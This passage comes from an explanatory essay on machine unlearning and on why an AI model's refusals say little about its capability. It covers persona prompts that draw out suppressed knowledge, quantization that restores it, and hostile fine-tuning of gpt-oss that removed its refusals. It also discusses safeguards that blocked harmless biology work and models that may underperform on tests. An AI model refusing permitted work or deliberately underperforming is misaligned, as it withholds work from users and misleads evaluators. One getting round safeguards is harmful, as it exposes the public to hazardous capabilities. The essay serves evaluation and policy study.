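| The model can't do the task | Tests with almost no refusals, good tools and extra training, judged against a threshold set in advance | Any method that gets the model to do the task | Holds only against attackers no better equipped than the testers |

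Recovering knowledge from a model can refute one of these claims without affecting the others. DeepSeek-R1's account of Tiananmen, given while playing "Unbiased AI", would refute a claim that R1 had unlearned the subject, but not a claim that DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss it. A model that recalls one fact, such as an author's birthplace, may still be unable to do a whole task, such as writing her biography.

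Lizzo and Heck propose three levels of evidence for claims of unlearning. The weakest comes from the original test questions, and most benchmarks stop there. Stronger evidence comes from asking for the same facts in other wordings, languages or scripts, and the strongest comes from deliberate attacks, including relearning. They want benchmarks to report which of these tests a claim has passed. A developer that had tried only the original English questions could then claim forgetting only on those questions.

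Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for models that behave as if they had been retrained without the data in question. In their example, a model trained on some mathematics problems becomes better at mathematics in general. If its developers later suppress its answers to those problems, it can still solve new ones, whereas a model retrained without the original problems would lack that skill. Yoon, Jun and No ask developers who only control a model's output to say so and not to claim deletion. The full paper, *Position* (2026), makes the same point about methods that act as external filters and leave the weights unchanged.

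Yoon and colleagues also warn that quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, can by itself bring back suppressed material. People often quantize downloaded models to run them on cheaper hardware, so a claim that a model has unlearned something could become false after release without anyone trying to recover the material.

### One model behind two products

A model's refusal to answer may reveal little about its capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, version 5.1, specifies that the two have identical weights. If Fable declines a biology question that Mythos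 answers, the difference can't come from what the model has learned.

The reply may not come from Fable. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says the model's safeguards pass many flagged queries to less capable models. In most Claude applications, flagged biology questions go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8. A tester who asks Fable biology questions may therefore be grading Opus 5's answers. This switch actually happens, unlike the hypothetical one from Alice to Bob, and a different model writes the answer.

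Anthropic allows for this in its own benchmarks. For protein design and cybersecurity, the page gives scores for Mythos 5.2 and not Fable 5.2, and it labels Opus 5.5's scores "without safeguards". A protein-design score for Fable might have mostly measured the safeguards. On one scientific research benchmark, where the page gives scores for both versions of the 5.2 model, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference to that kind of work.

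Anthropic can also change what Fable declines without teaching it anything. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they stopped too many harmless requests. It kept the blocks on virology, toxicology and other work that could be used for both good and harm. Someone could have had a harmless question refused before the change and answered after it, although the model had presumably learned no biology in between.

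### Testing a model that has stopped refusing

Refusals can hide almost any level of ability. Suppose a model refuses a share f of the questions in a test and gets a share a of the others right. Its score is (1 − f)·a. Had it tried every question, it could have scored anything from

(1 − f)·a to (1 − f)·a + f

If a = 60% and the model refuses a tenth of the questions, the range is 54% to 64%. If it refuses nine tenths, the range is 6% to 96%, and we learn very little from the test.

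Developers therefore test versions of their models that rarely refuse. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon.

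Anthropic found that refusals lowered the results of its expert exercises, its trials of how much the model helps people, and its automated tests for the lower threshold. Several of the scores it reports for Mythos 5.1 therefore come from an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

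The formula supports that judgment for open refusals, since refusing 3% of the questions can lower a model's score by at most three percentage points. It doesn't limit how much a model can underperform on the questions it answers, because the tester counts each answer as the model's best even if the model wasn't trying its hardest. Signs of poor effort are therefore more worrying than a few refusals.

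Anthropic says that nobody can be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 reaches the lower threshold, and it applies the protections that threshold calls for. But it does claim that the model falls short of the higher threshold, citing weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. These flaws appeared when the model tried, so they are much better evidence of a limit than a refusal would be.

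### The worst case for open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights has to consider what other people could train the model to do. OpenAI studied this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

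They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its score on a general science test held up. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and answer questions from specialist datasets.

One of the tests consisted of long questions about biological risk, on which human experts score roughly 20%. The released gpt-oss model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it did better than the experts. By the formula above, a model that refuses every question could have got any score if it had answered, so the zero gave no information about what gpt-oss knew.

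The improvement measures more than hidden knowledge, because the training also taught the model biology and the browser let it look things up. A version trained only to stop refusing gives a cleaner comparison. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI to show which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of capability, and OpenAI responded by publishing results for such a version.

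Other tests did find limits. The fully trained model scored below the expert baseline of 54% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with an outside group, SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach the "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

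In the cybersecurity tests, refusals weren't hiding any ability, because the released model never refused. Further training hardly improved its scores. Without hints, it solved none of the exercises in a simulated network. Wallace and colleagues trace most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level security puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker working on their own computer might have time for that many attempts, but making them on someone else's network would probably attract attention.

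The same study shows why "we filtered the training data" is a weaker claim than "the model never trained on it". OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut the text from several other biology sources by about half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. The two models may differ in other ways, but there is no sign that the halving removed much knowledge. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* did have a clear effect.

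OpenAI's conclusion also depends on the methods it tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools and fairly small datasets, and that training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved its performance more. The weights will remain available while training methods improve, so a test from 2025 can't show what someone could do with the same model several years later.

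METR made 17 recommendations about the study, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent requests fulfilled. The sixth was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, though it says this didn't change its conclusions.

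The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agrees that the newest model falls short of the higher biology threshold but asks what result would have crossed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell what would refute the claim that the model falls short. A developer could keep raising the threshold as its models improve, even without meaning to.

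### When an answer overstates what a model can do

A tester who takes a denial as proof that the model doesn't know something underestimates the risk, as the zero for gpt-oss shows. Trusting another character's answer can lead the tester to overestimate it, since the answer may be fluent but wrong.

Anthropic's human testers found that the helpful-only model produced optimistic plans in which some figures were guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten or more. It readily revised the plans when someone objected. Testers usually caught the errors if they knew how to challenge the model, but otherwise carried them forward. Anthropic notes that these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the released one.

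The testers also disagreed. Two chemistry experts found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. How much the model helps evidently depends on who is using it and what they ask for, so one expert's impression or one alarming transcript is weak evidence either way.

Automated grading doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic plans to drop one of its biology tests because the grader may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would. METR mentions that an early version of the laboratory-protocol test made models look better than they were, so OpenAI had to correct it and rerun all the models.

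In a harmless example, Mythos 5.1 declines ordinary factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when answering from memory. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The new model may only be guessing more often, but a tester who counted only the correct answers would conclude that it knows more.

If a company overestimates what a hosted model can do, it blocks legitimate work until it corrects the error, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a company that underestimates a model and publishes the weights can't take them back.

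### Erasing personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw their consent or the company no longer needs the data. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The regulation doesn't specify what erasing data from a model's weights would involve, so people disagree about what counts as erasure.

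Yoon and colleagues read the right as a duty to remove the data's influence and not only its visible traces, which would mean the company's model should behave like one retrained without the data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed the related question of when a model trained on personal data is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. In the Board's opinion, the likelihood of obtaining the data from the model, either by extracting it directly or through queries, must be insignificant. The Board said regulators should consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

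A model that only declines to name a person may fail both standards. A dentist might ask a company to erase what its model learned about her from an old news story. Afterwards, the Assistant says it has no information about her, but the model still names her town when it writes as a reporter. A model retrained without the story couldn't do that, so the company hasn't removed the data's influence. The regulators' test depends largely on how likely anyone is to get the information this way. Users of a hosted chatbot may be unable to leave the chat format, but the company can because it has the weights, and so can anyone else if it publishes them.

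Other kinds of suppression create new problems. A filter that blocks the dentist's name has to contain her name, so the company keeps part of what she asked it to erase. Training the model on falsehoods, as WHP+ does, conflicts with the GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* sets a lower standard for personal data than Yoon and colleagues do. Under the survey's standard, it is enough to weaken the model's internal representation of the data, provided the change survives brief retraining and attempts to find out whether a record was in the training data. This is closer to the regulators' concern with what someone could realistically extract. A polite denial still falls far short of this standard, and the retraining experiments show that many current methods would fail it too.

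Removal wouldn't give the dentist everything she might want either. Models generalize from their training data, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out, so a retrained model might still guess where she works. A chatbot with a search tool could also find the news story. If she wants the chatbot to stop talking about her, the company has to suppress the subject as well as remove the data. It also has to delete the story from its stored training data, or the next model will learn it again.

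### When suppression is enough

Copyright is the easiest case for suppression. Publishers usually object when a chatbot reproduces long passages of a book, and the company running the chatbot can prevent this by comparing each reply with the protected text and blocking close matches. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* judges suppression sufficient here under standard conditions, where people can only send the model questions. Ren and colleagues call suppression more practical for sensitive and copyrighted content, because true removal is hard to guarantee and may require changing all of a model's parameters. This argument holds only if copyright law restricts just the output. If a court decides that weights that have memorized a book are themselves a copy of it, filtering the replies will not help.

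Suppressing hazardous knowledge can also be better than removing it when the model is hosted. Anthropic's safeguards let vetted biologists use abilities that the company withholds from the public, whereas removing the knowledge would take it away from everyone. Anthropic can also loosen a filter that blocks too much or tighten one that someone has bypassed. To watch for misuse, it keeps data from Fable conversations for 30 days by default.

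For biology, Anthropic combines real-time filters, rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses when someone gets past the safeguards, and protection against theft of the weights. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. Not every refusal has to hold, because the company can respond when one fails. But the weights must stay secret, since a thief could run the model without any of these protections.

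Once weights are published, nobody can monitor every copy or update it after a failure, and OpenAI's own researchers reduced refusals in gpt-oss to nearly zero. For hazardous knowledge, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* therefore requires an unlearned model to be equivalent to one that never saw the material. None of the methods it reviewed meets this standard. A developer that wants to publish weights could instead filter the training data.

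For gpt-oss, OpenAI argued instead that the model wasn't capable enough to cross its High threshold even after hostile training, and that people could already download models about as good. It didn't rely on the model's refusals or claim to have removed all the hazardous knowledge. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second part of the argument, which is that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. They also expect the first part to stop working. They wrote in 2025 that if AI continued to improve at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High threshold, and developers would then need new ways to stop people from training a published model for harmful tasks.
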